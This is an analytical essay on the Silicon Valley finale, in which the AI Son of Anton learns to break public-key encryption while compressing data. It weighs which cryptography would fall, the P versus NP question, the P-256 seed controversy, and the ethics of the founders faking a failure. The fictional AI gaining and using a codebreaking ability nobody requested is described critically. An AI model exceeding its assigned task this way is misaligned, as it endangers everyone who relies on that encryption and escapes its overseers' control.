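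Son of Anton does more than compress data. Earlier in the season, it edits code and orders lunch. An AI that can write and test programs could search for a new algorithm deliberately, without relying on small rewards along the way. This was fiction in 2019, but by December 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and found weaknesses in real cryptography. Those systems had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, including mathematics, and researchers had generally given them the problems. None of the published results came from a network trained to save bandwidth.

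A polynomial-time attack could also be too slow for Gilfoyle's demonstration. If the number of steps grew with the tenth power of the key's length, a 256-bit key would take 256^10 steps, which is 2^80. That would be a historic theoretical result, but the attack would take far too long to unlock a car while people waited. The AI's method must run in polynomial time with a low exponent.

### What would fall and what would survive

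The damage would depend on which problem protects each system.

| Protection | What an attacker has to do | Given a fast method for discrete logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange, with ordinary numbers or curves | Find a secret exponent or number of copies | Falls |
| DSA, ECDSA and EdDSA signatures | Find the signer's secret key from the public one | Falls |
| RSA encryption and signatures | Factor a very large number | Falls if the method also works when the modulus isn't prime |
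| AES, the standard shared-key cipher, with a random key exchanged in person | Guess the key | Survives |
| One-time pad | Guess a random key as long as the message | Survives |
| Lattice-based post-quantum cryptography | Solve a problem about grids of points in many dimensions | Survives |

The word "general" in the script determines whether RSA is broken, because a method that works for any modulus can also factor numbers. To factor 21, for example, we first calculate that 2^21 modulo 21 is 8. The method then finds a smaller power of 2 that also gives 8, which is 2^3. Since 2^21 and 2^3 give the same result, 2^18 must give 1. Halving that exponent gives 2^9, which is 8 modulo 21, so 8 × 8 leaves a remainder of 1. Therefore 21 divides 8² − 1, which is 7 × 9. The largest number that divides both 7 and 21 is 7, and the largest that divides both 9 and 21 is 3, so 21 is 7 × 3. The same procedure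 works on the very large numbers in RSA, usually after a few tries with different starting values.

AES would remain unbroken, but it usually wouldn't protect web traffic from an attacker who could compute discrete logarithms. Many website visits begin with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, and the attacker could derive the AES key from it and decrypt the page normally. They could also decrypt recordings of old traffic this way.

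Forged signatures could do more harm than stolen messages. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for websites' public keys, has signed its certificate. With the authority's secret key, an attacker could impersonate any site. Hurst adds that replacing the authority's key doesn't help a device that still trusts the old one. An attacker could sign a fake software update in the same way, and phones and computers would install it.

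A one-time pad would survive even an AI with unlimited computing power. The sender and recipient share a random key as long as the message and use it only once, so every possible message of that length fits the ciphertext equally well, and the AI can't pick out the right one. Breaking the pad also wouldn't help the AI compress the data, because it would have to store the key, which would use up all the space saved by compressing the text.

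The discovery would therefore threaten some of the systems on Gilfoyle's list more than others. Banks and power companies would be in serious trouble because they use public-key cryptography for connections and software updates. A car would be vulnerable if it checks its owner's phone with public-key cryptography, but many ordinary key fobs share a secret with the car, and solving discrete logarithms wouldn't help against those. Nuclear launch codes are his weakest example, because a random code printed on a card can't be calculated from a public key. An attacker might still read or forge other military messages, depending on how the armed forces protect them. Gilfoyle's prediction that the AI would keep learning to break stronger protections doesn't follow from this discovery, since AES and lattice schemes rest on different problems and breaking each would require a new discovery.

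The same AI would get less from the internet in December 2026 than in 2019. Shor's algorithm threatens nearly the same systems as the AI would, so engineers have been replacing them with post-quantum ones. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for doing this. A British official told reporters that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of UK internet traffic (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Valsorda notes that post-quantum signatures are far less widely available than post-quantum key exchange, so the AI could still impersonate websites even where it couldn't read their visitors' messages.

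### Why this isn't P = NP

The blog Computational Complexity treats the founders' choice as a version of the question of what someone should do after proving that P = NP. Many people make the same connection, and the blog mentions that the episode shows diagrams of complexity classes in the background. But the AI's discovery is much narrower than a proof that P = NP.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. The discrete logarithm problem is in NP, because anyone given the answer 6 can check it by calculating that 5^6 modulo 23 is 8. If P equaled NP, a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, including this one.

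A fast method for the discrete logarithm problem could still leave other problems in NP, such as 3-SAT, as hard as before. 3-SAT asks whether a long list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. It is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the blog, nobody has shown that the discrete logarithm problem is NP-complete.

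There is also good reason to think that the discrete logarithm problem isn't NP-complete. If the question is "Is Richard's secret smaller than 4?", the secret itself proves that the answer is no, because anyone can check that it is 6. Such questions have a short proof whether the answer is yes or no. Nobody knows how to give a short proof that a 3-SAT problem has no solution. If discrete logarithms were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have short proofs of "no", which most researchers doubt.

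Some results from autumn 2026 show that progress on 3-SAT can help with discrete logarithms. Kanno's *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Have elliptic-curve signatures really been broken?") traces how this happened. In October OpenAI disproved a long-standing assumption about how slow 3-SAT must be, and Anthropic released a method for solving 3-SAT in subexponential time, meaning the work grows more slowly than any exponential. Other researchers then used the two companies' counting techniques to solve the elliptic-curve version of the discrete logarithm problem in subexponential time.

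Some people on social media took this to mean that the curves were broken. Kanno worked through one of the new methods, by Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren, for a key the size of P-256. One stage, which goes through combinations one by one, would alone take far more work than Pollard's entire attack. The method would have an advantage only for keys much longer than anyone uses, so it gives no reason to lower the estimate of 2^128.

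The discovery's value also depends on whether it proves P = NP or only solves discrete logarithms. Computational Complexity usually advises people who believe they have proved P = NP to mine a few bitcoins first, and it says Pied Piper should have done the same. Mining means searching for an input that makes a scrambling function give a very small output, and a practical method for every problem in NP would speed up that search. A method for discrete logarithms wouldn't, but it would let the founders steal other people's coins by forging the elliptic-curve signatures that authorize bitcoin payments.

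The blog also says that a cure for cancer would be worth broken encryption. A practical proof that P = NP might offer a similar trade, because many problems in science and industry are in NP. But fast discrete logarithms have few uses outside codebreaking. In the script, the medical benefits come from PiperNet's compression and spare computing power, and the codebreaking is a by-product.

### P-256 and the NSA

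The technologist Andy Manoske went through the math shown on the episode's screens in a December 2019 online thread. His joke there about P-256 and the NSA relies on an old suspicion among cryptographers.

P-256's designers derived part of the curve's equation by putting a long number, called a seed, through a scrambling function called SHA-1. This was supposed to show that nobody had picked the curve for a hidden weakness. But Valsorda explains that Jerry Solinas generated the seed at the NSA in 1997, and the agency never said how. In theory, someone who knew of a rare kind of weak curve could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve. Suspicion grew after the public learned that the NSA had put a deliberately weak random-number generator into another standard.

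One theory was that Solinas had scrambled an English phrase and then forgotten it. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the puzzle to an internal version of the company's AI model Claude without mentioning that theory, and Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. According to TWiT's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026), Claude guessed that the seeds came from a common 1990s random-number generator and tested the idea by simulating the output of several. An ordinary source for the seeds makes it less likely that someone hand-picked a curve, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that affects all curves of that size.

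The NSA's own choices give some reason to take that possibility seriously. In 2015 it dropped P-256 from its list of approved algorithms and kept the larger curve P-384. It also advised partners who hadn't yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so, which puzzled Koblitz and Menezes at the time. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency already knew of a computationally demanding attack on 256-bit curves. Wang's main evidence is that the NSA's 2015 list required 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA.

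That evidence is weak. The NSA publicly justified its advice by saying that quantum computers would eventually make elliptic curves obsolete. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, in a response included in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), considers P-256's absence from the approved list weak evidence of a new break, because the agency removed it a decade ago. The British official quoted by Martin also called the discovery behind the December warnings "new", though an agency that had kept such an attack secret might not have told its allies.

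## Is a faked failure the right answer? The founders' reasoning tested

A general method for discrete logarithms would do less damage than Gilfoyle predicts, but its owner could still forge software updates and impersonate banks. The founders therefore have good reason to do something drastic. Their case for faking a failure has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can remove the codebreaking ability from PiperNet and still have a working network.
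2. Launching PiperNet with that ability would be catastrophic.
3. If Pied Piper cancels the launch, rivals will suspect that it has found something worth copying.
4. If the launch fails humiliatingly, rivals will conclude that it has found nothing.
5. So the launch has to fail in public.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the founders had no better choice. They could have privately warned the people who maintain the world's cryptography, who could then have replaced the vulnerable parts. This option gets no serious discussion in the episode.

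### Testing the premises

The founders probably can't separate the codebreaking from the rest of the network in the few days before the launch. The AI and the compression have improved each other, so a programmer can't find the codebreaking in one place and delete it.

With more time, the founders might be able to keep Son of Anton from learning to break encryption. They could restore an older copy, have every phone compress messages before encrypting them, and retrain it. The AI would then gain very little by breaking encryption, but the founders would struggle to prove that it hadn't learned to do so anyway. They noticed the ability only because a period went missing, and an AI that could decrypt messages but had no reason to shorten them would leave no such clue.

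The second premise is sound even if we set aside the nuclear launch codes. PiperNet's software runs on users' phones, so the launch would give hundreds of millions of people a working codebreaker, and nobody could recall it from a decentralized network. If one user in a million tried to use it to break other people's encryption, a network of 200 million phones would have 200 attackers.

The founders probably overestimate how much a cancellation would reveal, because YaoNet already knows so much. It has copied Richard's code, and according to MEAWW, Laurie told him that she had come to RussFest to spy. Morrow adds that YaoNet was hoping to see whether Pied Piper had found a fix. Laurie learned from PiperNet's recovery that a fix existed. She could also get a clue to what it was from Colin, who later sided with YaoNet. He had shown investors the chart that Richard made by combining his compression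 with Gilfoyle's AI.

If Pied Piper then walked away from the AT&T deal, Laurie would learn only that something was wrong with the fix. That might not put her off. In Morrow's account, she didn't mind the idea of selling AT&T a network that didn't work, because by then she would have made "many multiples on my initial investment".

The fourth premise is the weakest. A failure discourages imitators only if they blame the idea for it, and they would have little reason to blame it for the rats. An engineer who traced the rats to a high-pitched tone would see that the tone had nothing to do with compression or the number of users, and a rival could leave it out. Gabe, who had restored the working code, knew that someone had put in a faulty version and that the faulty version had somehow come back. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists reverse engineering and hiring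 a rival's employees among the ways companies obtain each other's secrets. Rivals could have hired Pied Piper's engineers, who all needed new jobs after the collapse.

A spectacular failure also attracts investigators. Jamming GPS signals is illegal in the United States, so officials would have reason to examine the code. Shareholders who had lost money could also sue to see it. In the story, the plan works anyway, at least until a new generation of founders has forgotten Pied Piper.

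### Five options

The founders had at least five courses open to them.

| Option | What rivals could learn | What happens to vulnerable cryptography | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch PiperNet | The whole method, by studying the software | Attackers can break it at once | Forged signatures and stolen secrets worldwide |
| Launch without the AI | That PiperNet still can't handle a crowd | It stays in use | The network collapses, and so does the AT&T deal |
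| Cancel | That something is wrong with the RussFest fix | It stays in use | The deal and the network's benefits |
| Warn standards bodies privately | Nothing, unless the warning leaks | Engineers replace it over several years | The founders lose control of the secret |
| Fake a failure | That the idea seems worthless, if they believe it | It stays in use | The deal, the benefits and the deception |

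Launching without the AI would be the simplest way to fail, because it needs no faulty code. PiperNet would break down under the load, and Laurie would recognize the defect she had described to Richard. Nobody's GPS would be at risk. The founders would still be deceiving AT&T, since they would know what was coming, but they would have far less to cover up. But every competitor would learn that crowds were the problem, and anyone who set an AI to work on it might get the same result as Richard. The rats at least send people looking in the wrong direction.

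Pied Piper could also make a cancellation look ordinary by announcing a delay for technical reasons. New products are often late, and the company had been in trouble for years. The founders could use the time to retrain the AI, consult a cryptographer or decide whom to warn. But AT&T and the investors would press for a new date, and the founders would have to resist the money for months instead of days. Dinesh had already told them he couldn't be trusted to do that.

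Of the five options, only a private warning could end the danger. The others mainly affect how soon somebody else finds the method. Standards bodies such as NIST could then speed up the approval of replacements for Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve signatures, and browser makers, banks and phone companies could install them. Once they had finished, a fast method for discrete logarithms would be little use except for reading old recordings of encrypted traffic, and Pied Piper might even be able to launch PiperNet.

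### The benefits that the founders gave up

Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who writes for Computational Complexity, thinks the founders gave up too much. "I'd take broken encryption over cancer any day," he wrote in January 2020. He argued that people could still encrypt messages with quantum methods or with one-time pads handed over on USB drives.

A reader replied that Fortnow was right about the long term but that "economic and other chaos" might keep anyone from getting there. The one-time pads show how hard the short term would be. Every pair of people needs a separate pad, so 1,000 people who all want to write to one another need 499,500 pads. A pad also runs out once its owners have sent as much data as it holds. A bank could mail a drive to each customer, but a shopper couldn't safely buy anything from an unfamiliar website until a drive arrived.

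Another reply is that codebreaking wouldn't help to cure cancer, because the medical benefits come from PiperNet's cheap storage and computing power. Fortnow could answer that PiperNet runs only with the AI, so the founders can't keep the benefits and give up the codebreaking. That is true on the day of the launch, but researchers can already rent storage and computing power from other companies, so the founders are giving up cheaper genomic research rather than a cure. Refugees and students without an internet connection lose more, because many of them have no alternative. The objection is strongest against abandoning the network forever. If engineers replaced the vulnerable cryptography first, Pied Piper could deliver, a few years late, most of what it had promised.

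### What a warning would reveal

The founders face what Bostrom calls an information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. PiperNet's code is the kind he calls a data hazard. Like the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, it gives anyone who obtains it the details needed to do harm.

The idea that an AI can learn to break encryption by trying to compress encrypted data is an idea hazard. A well-equipped team might need only the idea, because it could work out the details itself. Bostrom notes that just showing that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed.

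An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility that is already public. By 2019, mathematicians had been looking for fast ways to compute discrete logarithms for more than 40 years, so a company had little reason to spend millions on another attempt. If it learned that somebody had succeeded, another attempt would look like a good investment.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. This supports the founders' decision to disguise their secret as a failure instead of refusing to comment. But it also makes getting caught worse, because a rival who found out that Pied Piper had thrown away a fortune on purpose would have better evidence of the method's value than any cancellation could provide.

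The founders could have given a warning without handing over the code. Suppose NIST creates a new public key and sends it to Richard. If he sends back the matching secret key, officials can check it at once, and they learn that he can break the system but not how he does it. In a small example using powers of 5 modulo 23, they would send him 8 and he would answer 6, because 5^6 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. If he did the same with a full-size P-256 key, nobody could dismiss him as a crank.

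Officials would still learn that a fast method exists. Unless Richard replied anonymously, they would also learn that it came from a company that combines compression with AI.

He would also have to decide whom to trust. NIST works with the NSA on cryptography, and the NSA could read a great deal of foreign traffic with the AI. The government might seize the code, or tell the founders to keep quiet while its own agencies used the method. Other governments that heard about the method would start looking for it themselves.

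### The odds of rediscovery

A worked example can show what the choice between hiding and warning depends on. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

If other groups would find the method at an average rate of r times a year, the chance that at least one finds it within t years is 1 − e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. If the rate is 0.1 a year, or once a decade, the chance over ten years is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 percent. It isn't 100 percent because some decades would have two or three discoveries and others none.

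If the founders hide the method and someone rediscovers it, the world will have done nothing to prepare. If a private warning lets the world replace its vulnerable cryptography in five years, the chance that someone rediscovers the method before then is only 39 percent. But if the warning leaks and attracts enough researchers to triple the rate of rediscovery, the chance rises to 78 percent, and the founders would have done better to say nothing for ten years.

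| What the founders do | Years of exposure | Yearly rate | Chance of rediscovery in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the method for ten years | 10 | 0.1 | 63% |
| Warn, with no leak | 5 | 0.1 | 39% |
| Warn, and a leak doubles the rate | 5 | 0.2 | 63% |
| Warn, and a leak triples the rate | 5 | 0.3 | 78% |
| Fake a failure that halves the rate | 10 | 0.05 | 39% |
| Fake a failure that halves the rate, then warn with no leak | 5 | 0.05 | 22% |

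If a leak doubles the rate of rediscovery, hiding and warning are equally risky, because five years at 0.2 carry the same risk as ten years at 0.1. In general, a warning lowers the risk if it shortens the world's exposure by a larger factor than it speeds up rediscovery. The founders can't be sure whether a warning would leak, but even if a leak would immediately triple the rate, warning is the better choice as long as the chance of a leak is below about 62 percent.

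The comparison stops at ten years, which favors hiding. If the world were still using the same cryptography after 20 years, the chance of rediscovery would be 86 percent.

But the world might change its cryptography without a warning from the founders, because quantum computers threaten the same systems. By December 2019, NIST had spent three years choosing post-quantum replacements. If that work was going to protect everyone by 2029, the founders only had to keep their secret until then.

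NIST's progress also suggests that five years is optimistic. It published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, and companies then had to install them. If the world needed eight years to respond to a warning, warning would be as risky as ten years of silence even if the leak raised the rate by only a quarter.

The faked failure can lower the rate only by discouraging people who would have imitated PiperNet. It has no effect on a mathematician or an AI company working on discrete logarithms for other reasons. If imitators account for half the rate, a completely successful deception reduces the ten-year risk from 63 to 39 percent, the same reduction as a warning that never leaks. The founders could have done both, ruining the launch and then warning NIST, which would have reduced the risk to 22 percent.

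The choice therefore depends on how much disclosure would speed up rediscovery, which the founders never discuss. The percentages also understate the value of a warning in one respect, because they treat every rediscovery as equally harmful. Four years after a warning, the most important banks and certificate authorities might already have changed their systems, so an attacker who found the method then would have fewer targets.

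### Every discoverer has to hide

Pied Piper's silence works only if everyone else who finds the method hides it too. Suppose five groups find it, and each has an 80 percent chance of hiding it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hide it is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. The chance would be higher if the groups reasoned in the same way, but even if they always made the same choice, it would be only 80 percent.

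*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this problem arises even when everybody means well. It considers several people who can each take some action, such as publishing a discovery, and who each want to do so only if it would benefit everyone. Each person estimates the benefit with a random error. If the action is harmful, whoever overestimates the benefit most may go ahead, and the others can't undo it. This is the "unilateralist's curse" of the title.

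If each person has a chance p of mistaking the harm for a benefit, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value of publishing is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would publish about 16 percent of the time. The chance that somebody publishes is about 50 percent with four people and 58 percent with five.

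Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position be more cautious the more of them there are. In one version of the model, the true value also varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If there are two people, each should then act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54, and if there are four, the threshold rises to 1. By this reasoning, founders who thought publishing the method would do slightly more good than harm should still not publish it. A private warning is a much smaller step, but some of the same caution applies because it might leak.

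The curse also applies to the founders' own plan. When any member of a group can spoil a project, the person who underestimates it most may be the one who stops it. At Pied Piper, that person is most likely Gilfoyle, since Morrow describes him as the character most aware of AI's dangers throughout the series. He persuades the other four, and the unlocked car is real evidence. But they all rely on his forecast of what the AI will do next, so their agreement doesn't amount to five independent estimates.

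The usual remedy is to share the evidence and decide together, but Bostrom and colleagues recognize that this may be impossible when the dispute is about whether to share the information. They suggest deferring to existing institutions where these can prevent one person from acting alone. For example, after two studies that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice. For the founders, the nearest equivalent would be to let a standards body decide. Bostrom and colleagues admit that an institution may be biased, and that deferring to national laws can let the country most willing to act decide for everyone.

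They also doubt that deference would have improved history. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it wrong to leak them, so a rule of following the majority would have kept the truth about the Vietnam War secret for longer. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply around this concession. The example doesn't help the founders much, because they acted to conceal information, so no outsider could point out a mistake. Ellsberg acted alone to reveal information, which allowed anyone who disagreed to argue with him in public.

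The secret also lasts only if nobody who knows it has a change of mind. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, vowed to tell nobody, and then told colleagues when war broke out. At Pied Piper, five people have to keep quiet. If each has a 98 percent chance of doing so in any one year, the chance that all five stay quiet for ten years is 36 percent. Richard nearly reveals the secret himself when he offers to show a film crew the code.

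### Investors, AT&T and the staff

Investors would have lost money however the founders stopped PiperNet, but the deception also wronged them. Jim Cramer tells his viewers to sell the stock, so members of the public presumably owned shares in a company whose officers knew its launch would fail. American securities law forbids officers from misleading shareholders about facts that would affect the price. As Patheos' *‘Silicon Valley’ Shows How to Make the World a Better Place* (2020) points out, the failure had to look accidental so that the founders would lose billions without going to jail. The disguise therefore protected the founders as well as the secret, so they should be less confident that they chose it for the right reasons.

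AT&T had accepted the ordinary risk that a new product might not work, but it hadn't agreed to lend its name and network to a planned failure. Gilfoyle's original design would also have jammed the GPS signals that ambulances and aircraft use. The founders were trying to protect strangers from a dangerous technology, but they don't seem to have considered how the sabotage might harm those same people.

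The employees lost their jobs, and the launch became a national joke that would follow them to their next ones. Richard had already lied to them about AT&T before RussFest. This time the lie was permanent, and people like Gabe, who had tried to make the launch work, shared the blame for software that filled cities with rats.

The founders could reply that shareholders and employees also depend on encryption to protect their bank accounts. If they knew everything, most of them would probably rather lose their shares or jobs than see encryption collapse. This is a good argument for stopping the launch but a poor one for ten years of silence, because the same people would want their banks to know that the encryption was breakable. Dinesh and Gilfoyle also have a conflict of interest. They sell security to customers while hiding a method that could defeat much of it, and The A.V. Club notes that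 they "manage to get rich in the process".

Nobody outside the group reviewed the decision. An independent cryptographer could have corrected Gilfoyle's forecast and told the founders about NIST's work on replacements. Consulting someone would have added a modest risk of a leak. With a sixth person as reliable as the other five, the chance of keeping the secret for ten years falls from 36 to 30 percent.

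Richard undermined the plan he agreed to by keeping a copy of the code. If hiding the capability was right, the working code was the most dangerous thing left, and he lost it, so a thief wouldn't need to rediscover anything. The A.V. Club describes the ending as a monster that has "just been sleeping" and may emerge into a world that has forgotten the danger. The best reason to keep a copy would be to prove the danger to someone who could act on it, but we only see him offer it to filmmakers.

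### The case for the founders

The founders had a few days to decide, and in December 2019 there was no finished replacement to install. If they had warned officials, the officials would have had to keep the secret for years while they finished the standards, and it would have spread as more engineers learned why the work had become urgent.

A leak could also do far more than triple the rate. A country that wants a nuclear bomb has to obtain uranium or plutonium, but this method needs only software and ordinary computers, and its basic idea can be stated in one sentence. If a leak multiplied the rate by ten, the chance of rediscovery within five years would be over 99 percent.

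The founders couldn't be sure that replacing the cryptography would help, either. The AI had done in days, without anyone asking, what mathematicians had failed to do in decades. It might have broken the lattice-based replacements too, although they rest on a different problem. In that case, a warning would have led the world through a long and expensive change to another broken system, and rivals would have learned that the search was worthwhile.

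Silence also left the founders free to change their minds, since they could warn NIST later but could never withdraw a warning. When people understand a danger poorly, it makes sense to start with the choice they can reverse. The founders also gave up a fortune and accepted ridicule to keep their secret, whereas companies usually use secrecy to keep an advantage. Patheos praises the series for showing that the reward for virtue may be only a clean conscience.

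These arguments justify stopping the launch, and they may justify hiding the reason at first, but they do much less to justify the ten years of secrecy that followed. The founders could have used that time to test the AI against lattice-based encryption on isolated computers. If the AI had failed to break it, they would have had some evidence that the replacement encryption was safe and a good reason to send NIST an anonymous warning. If the AI had broken it, they would have had a much stronger case for silence. Instead they dismantled the technology, and as far as the episode shows, Richard never used his copy to run the test.

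## What the makers intended and how critics and technologists responded

Mike Judge and Alec Berg, who ran the series, originally planned to end it with Richard open-sourcing his algorithm, which meant publishing the code so that anyone could read, use and change it. In a Hollywood Reporter interview quoted by Collider, Judge said they'd had this ending in mind since the second or third season. Berg gave Entertainment Weekly a slightly later date, about two seasons before the end.

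The plan came from a question about what an inventor owes the world. Berg told Hunt that the series was, "in pretentious terms", about Richard having invented fire. This raised the questions of whether Richard had a duty to protect his invention or use it to serve other people, whether he had a right to sell it, and whether he would be to blame if somebody used it to do harm. The writers decided that he shouldn't make money from it and would do more good by setting it free.

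The show's makers changed their minds about the ending while writing the last season, when their technical consultants told them about a "theoretical possibility of the end of encryption". Judge thought this would make a stronger and more dramatic ending. TV Insider reports that the story "was always going to be this way", but Judge contradicts that on the same page.

Berg calls the new ending "a slightly modified version" of the old one, which is fair as far as Richard is concerned, since he gives up his company and a fortune in both. But the old ending, which the writers had planned for years, would have given the invention away to everyone, while in the new one the founders get rid of every copy but one. Once PiperNet could break encryption, publishing its code would have been at least as dangerous as launching it.

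The new ending also damages Richard's reputation. Giving away a revolutionary algorithm would have made him famous, but in "Exit Event" he is known for the rats instead. Judge told Hunt that Richard "did get to save the world" and that it was very satisfying dramatically that he couldn't tell anyone. The documentary was added even later. Berg told The Hollywood Reporter that it seemed to suit characters who pretend to have failed while knowing they "succeeded beyond their wildest dreams".

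Berg had been thinking about the QWERTY keyboard, a theme that was dropped from the script. According to a story that historians dispute, typewriter makers arranged its letters to slow people down because early machines jammed if anyone typed too fast. Berg was interested in makers who deliberately choose a worse design because the better one would cause damage, much as the founders swap their working code for a faulty version. He said the takeaway of the finale is that "inventing things may not always be good for us."

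Berg and Judge had also met Andrew Mason, who started Groupon as a way to organize boycotts of companies and within months was running an enormous business that sold coupons. Berg said Mason talked a lot about whether people would look back on services like Twitter as horrible moments in the history of society.

Berg clearly wants viewers to admire the founders for stopping. In an interview quoted in Primetimer's *Silicon Valley ends with one of its darkest and most far-reaching episodes*, he said that "our guys had the foresight and the moral judgment to shut it down". He contrasted them with companies that would run a machine "lubricated with the souls of our users". Before the broadcast, Primetimer noted that Judge had hinted the finale might show technology's redemption. Berg's praise for shutting the network down doesn't necessarily extend to the ten years of silence that follow.

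### Where the rats came from

The joke that seems to explain the company's name was a late idea. The writers asked Todd Silverstein, a consultant, how the launch might fail, and they wondered whether the phones could give off a strange noise. Silverstein remembered living above somebody whose sonic pest repellent drove the rats and insects crazy, so they ran upstairs into his apartment. Sarah Walker, one of the writers, then connected this with the Pied Piper.

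When Hunt remarked that people thought the writers had been saving the joke for six years, Judge pretended that they had. Some viewers did think so. One fan wrote in *The final season of Silicon Valley*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, that they had been waiting for the punchline since the first season, convinced there had to be a reason for such a weird name.

The writers also tried giving Pied Piper a few episodes of success and found them less fun to write than the struggles. In the finale they wanted to give each character what they had earned. Berg saw Richard as an artist who had spent six years trying to be a businessman, and who would be happiest knowing he had built something great and working somewhere less cutthroat. The writers had more trouble with Gavin Belson, because they had meant to punish him and then realized they liked him.

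### The advisers

Jonathan Dotan, the co-producer who had pitched Pied Piper to real investors, was also the head technical adviser. The consultants read scripts, sent back notes and watched rough cuts. In "RussFest", Richard rants about what he has done with Gilfoyle's AI. Judge says he had cut much of the scene, and Dotan emailed him to insist on restoring an obscene line about gradient descent. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers, each time in the direction that most reduces the error.

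Neither showrunner claimed to understand everything the advisers gave them. Judge had worked as a programmer, but that was decades earlier. Berg compared the series to a medical drama, whose viewers can't understand the jargon but can follow the emotions attached to it.

Four Stanford professors appear briefly in "Exit Event", and Stanford Report (2019), the university's news service, interviewed them about their work on the show. Tsachy Weissman, the first to get involved, jokes that the writers had looked for the most esoteric subject that nobody understands and settled on compression.

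Weissman's student Vinith Misra, who devised the fictional algorithm, also gave the first season a way to measure it. The Weissman Score compares a compression program with a standard one:

W = α × (r / r₀) × (log T₀ / log T)

Here r is how many times smaller the program makes a file and T is how long it takes. The standard program's figures are r₀ and T₀, and α is a constant. Suppose a new program makes a file three times smaller in 10 seconds, and the standard one makes it two times smaller in 100 seconds. With α set to 1, the new program scores 3/2 × 2/1 = 3.

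The score is flawed because it depends on the unit of time. If we time the same two programs in milliseconds, they take 10,000 and 100,000, and the score falls to 3/2 × 5/4, or about 1.9. Even so, Weissman says some research papers have referred to the score.

Others in Weissman's group also helped. Dmitri Pavlichin wrote much of the technical material on the whiteboards. Idoia Ochoa, who had advised on earlier seasons, influenced the finale's reference to compressing genomic data. The line about helping scientists cure cancer therefore has some real research behind it, at least on storing DNA sequences.

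The producers asked the cryptographer Dan Boneh to invent something new that seemed real. His invention appears in the final episode, although he doubted that anyone could read it on the screen. He thinks it could lead to a new area of research. He had worried that his work was too mathematical for television, but several people on the production had studied mathematics at college.

Anat Admati studies finance and how companies govern themselves. She met Dotan through Weissman, who is her neighbor, and taught a course with him called "Is the Internet Broken?". Keith Winstein, a computer scientist, helps teach CS 181, Stanford's class on computers, ethics and public policy. The whiteboard in the last scene shows that Richard is teaching that class.

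The professors were enthusiastic but cautious about the story's realism. Weissman said the plot was "kind of out there" but not completely beyond what might happen in real life. He cited the conflict between compression and encryption, which explains why PiperNet would try to break codes, but he didn't say whether an AI could do it. Boneh, the best qualified of the four to judge that, talked about business instead. He said every start-up faces one or two of Pied Piper's problems, and Pied Piper faces all of them. Admati said the series exaggerates real ethical problems.

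Bill Gates advised the writers more informally. Dotan had kept in touch with Gates's staff for years, and in 2017 the writers spent an hour with Gates in Seattle. When they asked what advice he would give Richard, he said that if a foreign government wants you to explain your business, you should go in person. The writers considered putting him in the Senate hearing that opens the sixth season but saved him for the finale. He had memorized all his lines before he arrived.

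Morrow points out that Gates had recommended the series in 2018 to anyone who wanted to understand how Silicon Valley works. One reader of Morrow's review in the Palo Alto Daily Post stopped laughing when Gates appeared in the show because, in the reader's view, he had destroyed so many of the area's businesses.

### What the reviewers doubted

Most reviewers liked the finale. Les Chappell of The A.V. Club gave the episode an A, higher than the season (A−) or the series (B+). He admired the ending's irony and thought the founders could only choose "the lesser of two evils". CNN's review, republished by the Texas television station KVIA as *‘Silicon Valley’ cleverly follows the Pied Piper story to a logical end*, called the episode an "unexpectedly sobering cautionary tale" and described the founders' secret sacrifice as a quiet form of heroism. The review disclosed that AT&T owned both CNN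 and HBO.

Salon (2019) found the ending satisfying because it stayed true to the show's underdogs and let them succeed by failing. Rowles praised the characters for choosing "honor over money". Newsday's *‘Silicon Valley’ review* was also favorable, but noted that Judge and Berg ask whether the technology industry has done more harm than good without answering the question.

Fortune's technology newsletter published the harshest judgment. In *‘Silicon Valley’ Ends With a Whimper*, Pressman and Lashinsky (2019) called the finale boring and "not-particularly-funny", and thought it indulged its creators more than its viewers. They still praised the series as a perfect time capsule of one of the technology world's darkest periods.

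Berg would probably accept part of the complaint about the jokes. In 2019 remarks quoted in TVLine's *Why HBO's Silicon Valley Ended After 6 Seasons*, he said the series had begun with people trying to make some money and ended with people "literally trying to save the world", and that the higher stakes made it much harder to be loose and goofy. Judge said Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things", was less cute now that the company had broken things.

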